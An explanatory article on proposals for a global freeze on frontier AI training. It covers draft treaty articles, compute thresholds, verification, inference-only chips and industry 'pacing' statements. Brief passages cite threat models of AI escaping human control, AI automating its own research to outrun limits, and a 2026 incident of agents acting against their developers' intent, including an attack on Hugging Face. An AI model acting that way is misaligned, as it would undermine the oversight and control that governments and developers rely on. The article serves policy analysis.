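# A global freeze on frontier AI training in the cloud: the proposals, the verification problem and why governments have not taken them up

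## What a global freeze on frontier training would stop

Under a proposed global freeze on frontier AI training, all participating countries would, on the same day, stop training AI models above an agreed size. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them on many thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, so most versions of the idea would control the chips and the buildings that house them. No single well-known plan goes by this name. Parts of the idea appear in draft treaties that limit training, schemes for redesigning chips, and rules for companies that rent out computing power.

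One of the draft treaties, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt large training runs until people know how to safely build superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Scher and colleagues think learning how to do this could take decades. Their main worry is that such systems would escape human control, but they add that a halt would also help with misuse, mass unemployment and geopolitical instability.

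### Training, inference and FLOP

A frontier model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train the model by repeatedly running data through it, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, and it continues for as long as anyone uses the model. Many AI chips can do both training and inference, which is one reason outsiders find it hard to tell what a data centre is doing.

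In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes this as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. Post-training then adjusts the model.

The usual measure of a training run is its total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP at which some duty begins. Above it a developer might have to report the run, accept monitoring or not start at all. (The draft treaty forbids runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors those above 10²².)

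In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) base rules on the size of the pre-training run, measured in operations, because it is sometimes a proxy for risk and because they think the field understands AI safety too poorly to write rules around safety directly. An inspector can also calculate the number of operations from chips and days while a run is still going, whereas tests of what a model can do have to wait until there is a model. But the proxy is loose, since better methods let developers train more capable models with the same number of operations.

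### What "cloud" adds

A cloud provider owns data centres and rents computing in them to customers, who may be in another country. Frontier developers have quite different relationships with these providers. According to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, cloud partners own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025 and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026.

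Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab use their parent companies' data centres. Google develops frontier models, owns data centres and rents capacity to a competitor. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, belongs to a group that built its own data centres. The group now rents some of that capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

A freeze on rented computing alone would cover OpenAI and Anthropic but miss much of what Google, Meta and SpaceXAI do. A freeze "in the cloud" therefore has to apply to large data centres, whoever owns them. When a developer rents computing, a second company knows who the developer is and how many chips it has taken, and some proposals would put duties on that company.

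The rule would also have to extend well beyond today's frontier developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI) at roughly 20 to 30 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Google and Meta owned about another third, counting chips for all purposes. Many chips that have never trained a frontier model could help train one if enough of them were used together.

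### How many chips, for how many days

The thresholds are easier to picture as numbers of chips. Different AI chips can be counted in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their speed. If one H100-equivalent performs 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second and does useful work for 40 percent of a training run, it contributes an average of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second.

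- A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips takes 10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.
- A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips takes 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

The assumed speed is somewhat low. Epoch AI defines the unit by the H100's rate for 8-bit arithmetic, which is fast but imprecise. That rate is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate and the same 40 percent utilization, the two runs would take about 15 and 73 days.

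In principle, a developer can finish the same training run in half the time by using twice as many chips. Developers have scaled up training both by adding chips and by running them for longer. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the growth in training scale since 2018 to longer runs, and notes that developers who cannot lengthen their runs further could add chips or spread the work over several clusters. A threshold counts total operations because a rule that limited only cluster size or only run length would let developers increase the other.

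The same arithmetic applies to published estimates for known models. Scher and colleagues took the figures for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B from Epoch AI's database in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* includes the original GPT-4. The Grok 4 figure comes from a July 2026 copy of a summary in which Epoch AI called the model's training run the largest known.

| Model and release date | Estimated training FLOP | Time on 1,000 chips | Time on 100,000 chips |
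| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | over 10²⁵ | over 289 days | over 2.9 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | about 4 × 10²⁴ | 116 days | 1.2 days |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | about 5 × 10²⁶ | about 40 years | 145 days |
| gpt-oss-120B (August 2025) | about 5 × 10²⁴ | 145 days | 1.4 days |

Many developers do not publish their training compute, and Epoch AI estimates that the figure for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so some later models probably used more than Grok 4.

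The table also shows that "freeze" can cover very different policies, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁶, a factor of 500. A limit at the upper end would stop a few enormous projects, while one at the lower end would stop new models of a size that OpenAI passed in 2023, and inspectors would have to worry about anyone with a thousand chips and a free month. It is an open question how low a limit can be and still be enforceable. The forum post *Is a pause enforceable?*, which introduces a paper on the subject, suggests that every such policy may have a breakdown point, a run size too small to police.

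### The same limit, the same day, the same checks

In June 2026 Anthropic fairly described a unified freeze as one in which several major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, would stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify (AFP, in Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development*, 2026).

The freeze has to be global because a partial stop mostly gives the lead to whoever keeps training. Scher and colleagues guess that an American pause alone would last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An American-Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years. The coalition they propose would therefore press other states to join, offering security guarantees and access to permitted AI and keeping sanctions in reserve.

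A freeze that applies the same rule to every country is hard to draft. Countries would have to agree on which training counts toward the limit, because the same number of FLOP would be a stricter limit in a country that counted all training than in one that counted only pre-training. They would also have to decide whether a developer could finish a run that began before the freeze, such as a 145-day run started the week before. If so, every developer would have a reason to start a very large run during the negotiations. The same rule would also affect developers unequally. Under a limit below the present frontier, developers who trail could train up to it while the leaders stood still, and Scher and colleagues count the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

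These checks are called verification. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines it, in general terms, as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". In a unified freeze, every party has to be able to verify the others. Chinese officials would need as much assurance about data centres in Texas as American officials would about those in Inner Mongolia.

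### What would carry on, and what people dispute

People could keep using existing models and the chatbots, coding tools and other products companies have built on them. The draft treaty also allows specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Small training runs would continue, either freely or under supervision.

A freeze on large training runs alone would leave much of a developer's computing untouched. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025. It earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Under such a freeze, OpenAI could therefore keep serving customers and running many of its experiments. Scher and colleagues consider this a serious gap and would also restrict some research, which goes beyond a freeze in the strict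 sense. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers a broader restriction for a temporary American pause, under which companies would have to use all their computing to run inference for outside customers. This would stop small experiments as well as large training runs.

One disputed case is fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model a little further on a smaller set of examples, such as legal documents. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, the model's original training took 5 × 10²⁴, and the fine-tuning adds 10²². If the rule counts the model's whole history, the fine-tuning is illegal, and so is any other adjustment to that model, including the repair of a safety fault. If the rule counts only new operations, a developer can keep improving an old model through a long series of steps, each well below the limit. Both readings are plausible, and a treaty would have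 to choose one or set a separate allowance.

Reinforcement learning raises the same difficulty, and much of the work also looks, from outside, like serving customers. The model attempts tasks, a scoring program grades the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Generating the attempts is inference, which is also how a model answers customers' requests. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pre-training but acknowledge that agreements may later need to focus on post-training or inference.

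Inference could also lose its exemption because AI systems might use it to do AI research themselves. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restricting training and restricting inference as separate capacities that authorities may need, with inference restricted partly to prevent uncontrolled research of this kind. If an existing model can already do that research, it can continue without another training run, so a freeze on training makes most sense before such a model exists.

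### Five things that are not a freeze

A freeze sets the limit at or below the present frontier, so that nobody trains the next larger model. A cap is a standing ceiling that may be far above anything yet built. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that on 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before each successive threshold. Developers could keep training larger models under those limits.

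In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Such a ban forbids a result, and inspectors would have trouble enforcing it because nobody knows what scale of training would produce superintelligence. Scher and colleagues therefore add limits on FLOP to their ban, using a freeze to enforce it. Governments could also adopt a freeze because of other concerns, such as cyberattacks or unemployment, without taking any view on superintelligence.

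A pause by one company binds only that company. Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, and UA.News reported that smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

Pacing means slowing frontier development without halting it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and argues for going slowly enough to steer. The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström sharply criticizes him for proposing to slow down rather than stop. Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei wanted to slow to 50 when the sane course was to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he raised Amodei's proposed speed in the analogy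 from 50 to 85.

A freeze on frontier training would let builders keep building data centres, as long as nobody used them for a forbidden run. A moratorium on building data centres would stop construction but leave existing chips free to train. Epoch AI's median estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, while the 145-day run in the example used 100,000. Some researchers want to intervene at the chip factory instead. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of one research group describe a "hardwired pause", in which manufacturers stop making chips that can train frontier models but continue to make chips that can only run approved ones, and the older stock gradually leaves service.

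### What "seriously considered" could mean

Researchers have considered a freeze seriously. The draft treaty has numbered articles, commentary and precedents, and the hardwired pause proposal concludes that a global pause is feasible and could last a decade or more.

Companies' endorsement has been mixed. Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, later signed a statement asking the US government to help develop the tools for controlling the pace. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause.

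In the strictest sense, a government takes up a freeze when it proposes one in negotiation, with a limit, a date and checks that another government could accept or refuse. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for control of frontier models, which had 22 endorsements according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They asked for mandatory testing, common standards and a possible UN institution to enable verification, but not for a halt to training. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the call.

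## The case for a freeze now

People outside government have been asking for a halt since March 2023. That month, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Developers carried on, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used tens of times as much training compute as GPT-4.

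Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht two months after the letter. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, describes it as a volunteer movement that wants an international pause on frontier training until developers have proved their systems safe, and lists no policy victories for it so far. The superintelligence statement of late 2025 also set conditions for going ahead rather than a fixed date. The September 2026 appeal, announced in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*, covers frontier AI in general, including systems well short of superintelligence.

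Neither the 2023 letter nor the 2025 statement set a limit in FLOP. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement to show what the prohibition called for in the 2025 statement could look like in practice.

### Why supporters would not wait for a warning

Supporters of an immediate freeze think the danger may become clear only when it is too late to act. Since nobody can say in advance how much training is too much, Scher and colleagues conclude that governments should set the limit low and early, because they might not get a chance to lower one that was too high.

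Stopping before a dangerous model exists also has a practical advantage. Running a copy of a frontier model takes far fewer chips than training it. Once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe simply by running, a ban on further training leaves that model in place. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, they would then have to inspect even small clusters, and either monitor inference for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or check that chips run only approved models. A model that can do AI research raises a similar problem, because it could find more efficient training methods and so weaken any limit on hardware.

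The draft agreement leaves inference largely alone because its drafters judged, in August 2025, that using existing models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. *The Closing Window* still assumed a year later that existing systems were not catastrophically dangerous. These judgements may not last. In 2026 AI agents acted in ways their developers had not intended. Nautilus cites the example of the attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Supporters of a freeze can cite such incidents as a reason to act quickly, but they also make it less plausible that freezing training alone would be enough.

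The argument for a freeze does not depend on catastrophe being likely. Scher and colleagues reason from a 10 percent chance of human extinction. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task, so most put it lower. But societies already take strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 percent would still have to explain why AI deserves a looser standard. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan has serious drawbacks. It would give up useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse.

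The drafters also want a freeze that could last for decades, mainly because they think alignment, making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is difficult. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. One alternative is a short pause in which AI systems do the alignment research. The drafters reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that stronger ones may already be too dangerous to trust with it. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher objects that racing ahead of China first would leave only a couple of months for the safety work.

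*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) offers formal support for pausing early, although for a reason few supporters of a freeze would give. It models a lab that pauses while its computing keeps growing. The lab's existing AI model poses some risk during the pause, but the added computing later lets the lab move faster through the more dangerous stages and spend less time at each. In the paper's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.0282 to the measure of accumulated risk and later reduces it by 0.201. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the total. The result assumes that the risk from each advance grows at most in proportion to speed. It also assumes that computing keeps growing during the pause, which a halt to chip production would prevent, so it does not automatically apply to a long freeze.

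A developer who accepted all of this would still have a reason to continue, since its competitors would take its place at the frontier. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. Countries face the same problem, though perhaps in a milder form. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. Slower American progress would therefore slow Chinese developers too, and the article concludes that the United States could regulate alone without losing its lead. This is a good argument against the claim that a country can never slow down by itself, but it does not help much with a halt lasting decades, because even a 14-month lead is short by comparison.

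### The draft agreement, article by article

Article I of the draft by Scher and colleagues would bar every member country from building superintelligence and from any activity that materially advances toward it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for this, so the draft treats unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

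Article III puts the United States and China in charge. They are the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and each can veto the decisions of the technical body that coordinates inspections. Under Article XIV the Council can amend the agreement without the consent of the agreement's other members. The drafters argue that this arrangement reflects where power over AI lies and allows the rules to change quickly. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change the FLOP limits alone for thirty days.

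Articles II and IV set the limits. The last column of the table shows how long a run of each size would take on 16 H100 chips, using the drafters' assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization.

| Size of one training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, new model | Report, approval and monitoring | 7.3 days to 2 years |
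| Over 10²⁴ FLOP, new model | Forbidden | Over 2 years |
| Over 10²³ FLOP, further training of a finished model | Forbidden | Over 73 days |

In the monitored band, a developer must give inspectors supervised access to its code and data, and may use only methods on an approved list. The run cannot start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing. An American company would therefore need a Chinese inspector's written approval for a training run that sixteen chips could finish in eight days. The technical body can stop a run if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also permit exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for purposes such as medical technology.

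Article V gives each country 120 days to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into larger facilities and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The drafters expect inspectors to find data centres with 100,000 chips easily, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100, the range that includes the 16-chip limit.

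Article VI requires inspectors to track new chips from the factory to a declared data centre, and stops production at any factory they cannot monitor. Countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. They could still rent computing from data centres in member countries, because inspectors would be watching those chips whoever the customer was, but members could withdraw this access if necessary. Article VII requires continuous checks on how chips are used, and owners must switch off any chips that inspectors cannot check.

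Articles VIII and IX restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread over many sites, and better AI chips. Members would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The drafters dislike these restrictions but see no other way to stop better methods from undoing the limits on computing.

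Article X adds intelligence gathering, protection and asylum for whistleblowers, and up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country. A country must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's decision. But the Council decides by consensus, and the article does not remove a suspected member's vote. This is a surprisingly large gap, because as drafted, China and the United States, the two countries that matter most, could each block inspections on their own territory. Each country's intelligence services could still watch the other, and Article XI gives an accused country five days to explain itself.

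Under Article XII, members start enforcement with sanctions and similar pressure and may, as a last resort, use sabotage, seize chips or launch military strikes on data centres. They could act against countries that never joined, and other members would agree not to retaliate. Under Article XIII, the technical body tests newly trained models to see whether the limits still make sense.

The agreement has no end date, and its articles set no conditions for ending it. In the accompanying discussion, the drafters suggest several, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a single AI project under global monitoring. Article XV lets a country withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. The drafters acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear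 non-proliferation treaty.

### What happens to the models people already use

By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. They had published the weights of many, so no government could recall every copy. The draft would let people keep using these models, and for a time the best models available would be old ones that nobody could legally train again. Scher and colleagues compare their limit to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, but their draft would not require anyone to scrap existing models.

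The proposal sets the limit this low to leave a margin for better training methods. It cites an estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so after one more year of progress at that rate, an equivalent model could be trained within the limit.

The separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training is one answer to the fine-tuning problem. It would let a developer repair a fault or adapt a model to legal documents, but not rebuild the model. The limit equals 2.5 percent of the original training compute for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.02 percent for Grok 4.

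Two weaknesses remain. First, the limit applies to each run, and the draft has no rule for adding up a series of runs on the same model. Inspectors would see any run above 10²² FLOP and could refuse it, but a developer could carry out smaller runs without telling anybody. Second, as the table shows, someone with 16 H100s, the most anyone may hold without monitoring, could pass the limit on further training in about 73 days. One such run would probably change a frontier model only modestly, but for published models the limit would still depend more on people obeying the law than on control of chips.

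### Who can make an AI chip

Controlling chips is feasible because very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. ASML relies on one German firm, Zeiss, for its mirrors. Shipping one of ASML's machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint, so a secret delivery would be difficult. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, which do the calculating, and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

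Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory are better places to intervene in this chain than advanced logic. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on AI video generation, cites an estimate that the four largest AI chip designers used about 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic production. A halt in packaging or memory would therefore mainly affect AI, whereas phones, laptops and much else also depend on advanced logic.

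China is the main exception to the concentration of the AI chip industry. Its largest chipmaker, SMIC, can make AI chips with older lithography machines, though PauseAI's *building the pause button* notes that many of them are faulty. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign parts. *How to Catch a GPU* judges that factories for frontier AI chips are so large and complex that nobody can now build one in secret. Fithian thinks other countries could greatly slow an open effort by a major power but might not stop it. According to If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, the key companies are mostly in countries traditionally allied with the United States. This makes a freeze easier to enforce, but Chinese negotiators may reasonably ask whether the United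 States and its allies would control the enforcement.

Supporters also use the state of the chip supply to argue for acting soon. The forum post *we need a hardware moratorium now* claims that the economic and political difficulty of stopping is growing exponentially, and that stopping will become politically impossible within a few years. The date is a guess, but the trend is plausible because every new data centre has owners, lenders and customers who would lose money in a freeze. Scher and colleagues add that large secret government facilities probably do not exist yet, and that governments may start building them once they understand the stakes.

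### The hardwired pause

The draft agreement lets factories keep making chips that can train frontier models, and relies on inspectors to stop people from using them for that purpose. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper that proposes removing the hardware's ability to train models. Three of them, the economist Barry Eichengreen, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, summarised the plan in Mint.

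Manufacturers would switch from training-capable chips to inference-only ones, and data centres would retire the old stock as the new chips arrived. Researchers might keep some training-capable chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared, open work.

Some companies already make chips with a single model's design and weights built into the circuit. Few customers want them, because a better model soon comes out. A freeze would remove that problem and create a market for the hardware that the freeze depends on. One drawback is that no update could repair the chip if someone later found a fault in the model's weights.

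This plan differs most from the draft agreement in retiring the old chips, which addresses a problem that *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes in a formal model. If computing keeps growing during a pause, a country that cheats can reach and pass the frozen frontier sooner each year, even though nobody's models have improved. Deterring cheating then takes more and more monitoring, until it requires more than both countries are willing to accept. Scher and colleagues would let the Council slow this growth by limiting annual chip production, while the hardwired pause would shrink the stock of chips that can be used for training.

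The hardwired pause would also lengthen the time a country needed to break out of the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries dismantled both the existing chips and the supply chain, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that this was not clearly worth the loss of useful AI. The hardwired pause would cause a shorter delay, because the factories would survive and could return to making training-capable chips. Inspectors would have to stay in the factories for as long as the pause lasted.

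At first, the plan has no advantage over the draft agreement. Factories would need time to produce the new chips, and until then governments would have to register the old ones and verify that nobody was training on them. Fithian told Nautilus that the tools for this are still under development. He finds the scale of the problem encouraging, though, because such a large training project would be hard to pass off as ordinary business. He estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips, and says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

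### Can an inference-only chip exclude training?

Whether the claim is sound depends on the kind of chip. Training and inference both pass data forward through the model, but training also works backwards from each error to calculate how every weight should change. A chip with fixed weights cannot make these changes to the model inside it, so the claim is sound for this type.

A more flexible chip, able to run any approved model, is harder to secure. Both the forward and the backward calculations consist largely of matrix multiplication, which an inference chip must do well. Designers can leave out or restrict other operations that training needs, but determined engineers might find slow ways around the restrictions. Holliday claims only that such chips would not be practically useful for training, not that they could not do it. Designers could also lock the chip to approved models. Scher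 and colleagues cite an estimate that on-chip controls able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop.

Even perfect inference-only chips could contribute to training. An approved model running on them could generate millions of examples or worked solutions, and a smaller number of training-capable chips could then train a new model on them. Inference-only chips would make training-capable ones scarcer, but each remaining training-capable chip might achieve more.

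Developers can also make a model perform better without changing its weights, by having it reason at length, attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer, or work as an agent with software tools. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), methods like these can bring models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP up to frontier-level performance. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the consequences for governance depend on whether developers use the extra inference to serve customers or to train further models. Inference-only chips obstruct much of the training use but do not limit inference for customers. The draft agreement does not ban new prompting methods either, although its technical body would watch for any that made old models much more capable.

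Holliday says, fairly, that the chips would prevent recursive self-improvement through the training of new models. But approved models could still help researchers look for more efficient training methods, and anyone who had kept some old chips could use the results.

### What a ten-year pause assumes

The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other is doing so. It also needs a nearly complete count of existing chips. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday acknowledge in Mint that either government might lose patience, and they expect the owners of the approved models to become privileged monopolists unless regulators intervene.

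Supporters have looked for precedents in nuclear arms control. The forum post *ai breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable ai pause* cites the 2015 Iran nuclear deal and attributes its collapse mostly to political pressures that had little to do with its design. The post may be right about the design, but a ten-year pause would have to survive such pressures too.

Enforcement gets easier over time on the hardware side, because AI chips typically last only a few years in service. Better training methods make it harder by reducing the number of chips a cheater needs, and the three Berkeley professors say the length of the pause depends partly on how fast those methods improve. Training a model at ten times Astra's scale would take about a million chips today. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, the same result would take about 17 chips after ten years. If a freeze slowed the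 improvement to 1.5-fold a year, it would take about 17,000, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre of that size.

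## The case for preparing a freeze and using it only under stated conditions

Even supporters of an immediate freeze expect a lot of work before one could hold. Governments would have to find the chips, register them and agree on how to check them. They could start that work now and decide later whether to stop training. Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who according to Quartz (2026) wrote Anthropic's June call for an option to slow or pause, took roughly this position. They pointed to arms control as a model, but Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* found that the company offered few specifics.

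The main reason to prepare a freeze in advance is to save time. Suppose a warning sign appears W months before serious harm, governments take D months to agree on a halt, and companies and inspectors take B months to carry it out. The halt comes in time only if D + B is less than W. Nobody can choose W, but preparation shortens B, because the chip registers, inspectors and legal powers already exist, and it probably shortens D, because negotiators start from a finished text.

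Preparation also requires less agreement than a freeze, since people who disagree about whether development should stop can still agree to build the means of stopping it. But a government with a chip register and inspectors may use them for purposes other than safety. Preparation could also replace a decision, with officials spending years designing a freeze while developers train the models it was meant to prevent.

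In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models show researchers a great deal about what goes wrong, so an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

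Amodei's argument implies that a pause becomes more useful as models become more capable, up to some point just short of danger. Scher and colleagues, who support an immediate freeze, doubt that anyone can locate that point.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

The best-known request for preparation is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of frontier companies published on 28 July 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The signatories think their companies could be close to automating AI research, and that the resulting systems might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They add that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

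The signatories therefore asked Washington to back international work on technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) describes these as tools for slowing down "if it ever becomes necessary", but the signatories left open when anyone should use them.

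The request is also narrower than it may look, because "automated AI development" means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers. A government could meet the request with rules on how companies use AI internally, without limiting the size of training runs.

Comments from the signatories, collected by The Decoder, show that they did not have to agree on much to sign. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not become sprawling. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would like the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Dawn Song, an AI researcher at Meta and a professor at Berkeley, worries that frontier agents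 can already find and exploit real software flaws.

A signature is therefore weak evidence that someone would support a freeze, and Sawyer's is hardly evidence at all. The signatures do show that people who expect to disagree about when to stop can still want the same preparations. OpenAI took a similar position as a company when it backed "coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when needed". The Decoder observed that the same blog post also listed building an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's goals.

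### What Amodei and OpenAI would limit

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. In the first, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are independent experts with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, though the company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable.

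Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so this step would need a waiver from the US government. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Infobae objects that Anthropic commits only to being watched, while any slowdown depends on others. The objection is fair, but the other steps could hardly work without evaluators, because companies that agree to slow down need to know whether their competitors have done so.

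Amodei also wants American companies to slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026). ChinaTalk's estimates of that lead run from 6 to 14 months. Amodei would protect it with export controls on chips and measures against distillation, which is training a model on a competitor's outputs. Even if those measures worked perfectly, a 14-month lead would cover only the lower end of the extra year or two he hopes for.

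In his essay of 30 November, he turns to domestic law. Two of the essay's five principles would slow development directly. One is a speed limit on self-improvement. For an initial 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to help build the next frontier models, except for safety work. UA.News reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. If a developer produced such a model every six months, the legal wait would cover between a third and a half of the time between models, and Anthropic's wait about 8 percent. During the wait, the developer could still use its older models for the same work.

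The other principle is pacing. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing. Under his proposal, a company could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold until its safety measures had improved to match. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei does not suggest what they should be.

This is the closest he comes to a freeze. If an agency set a threshold at the present frontier and no company could show adequate safeguards, every American developer would have to stop at that level. But the halt would bind only companies under American law, and would end for each one as soon as it satisfied the agency.

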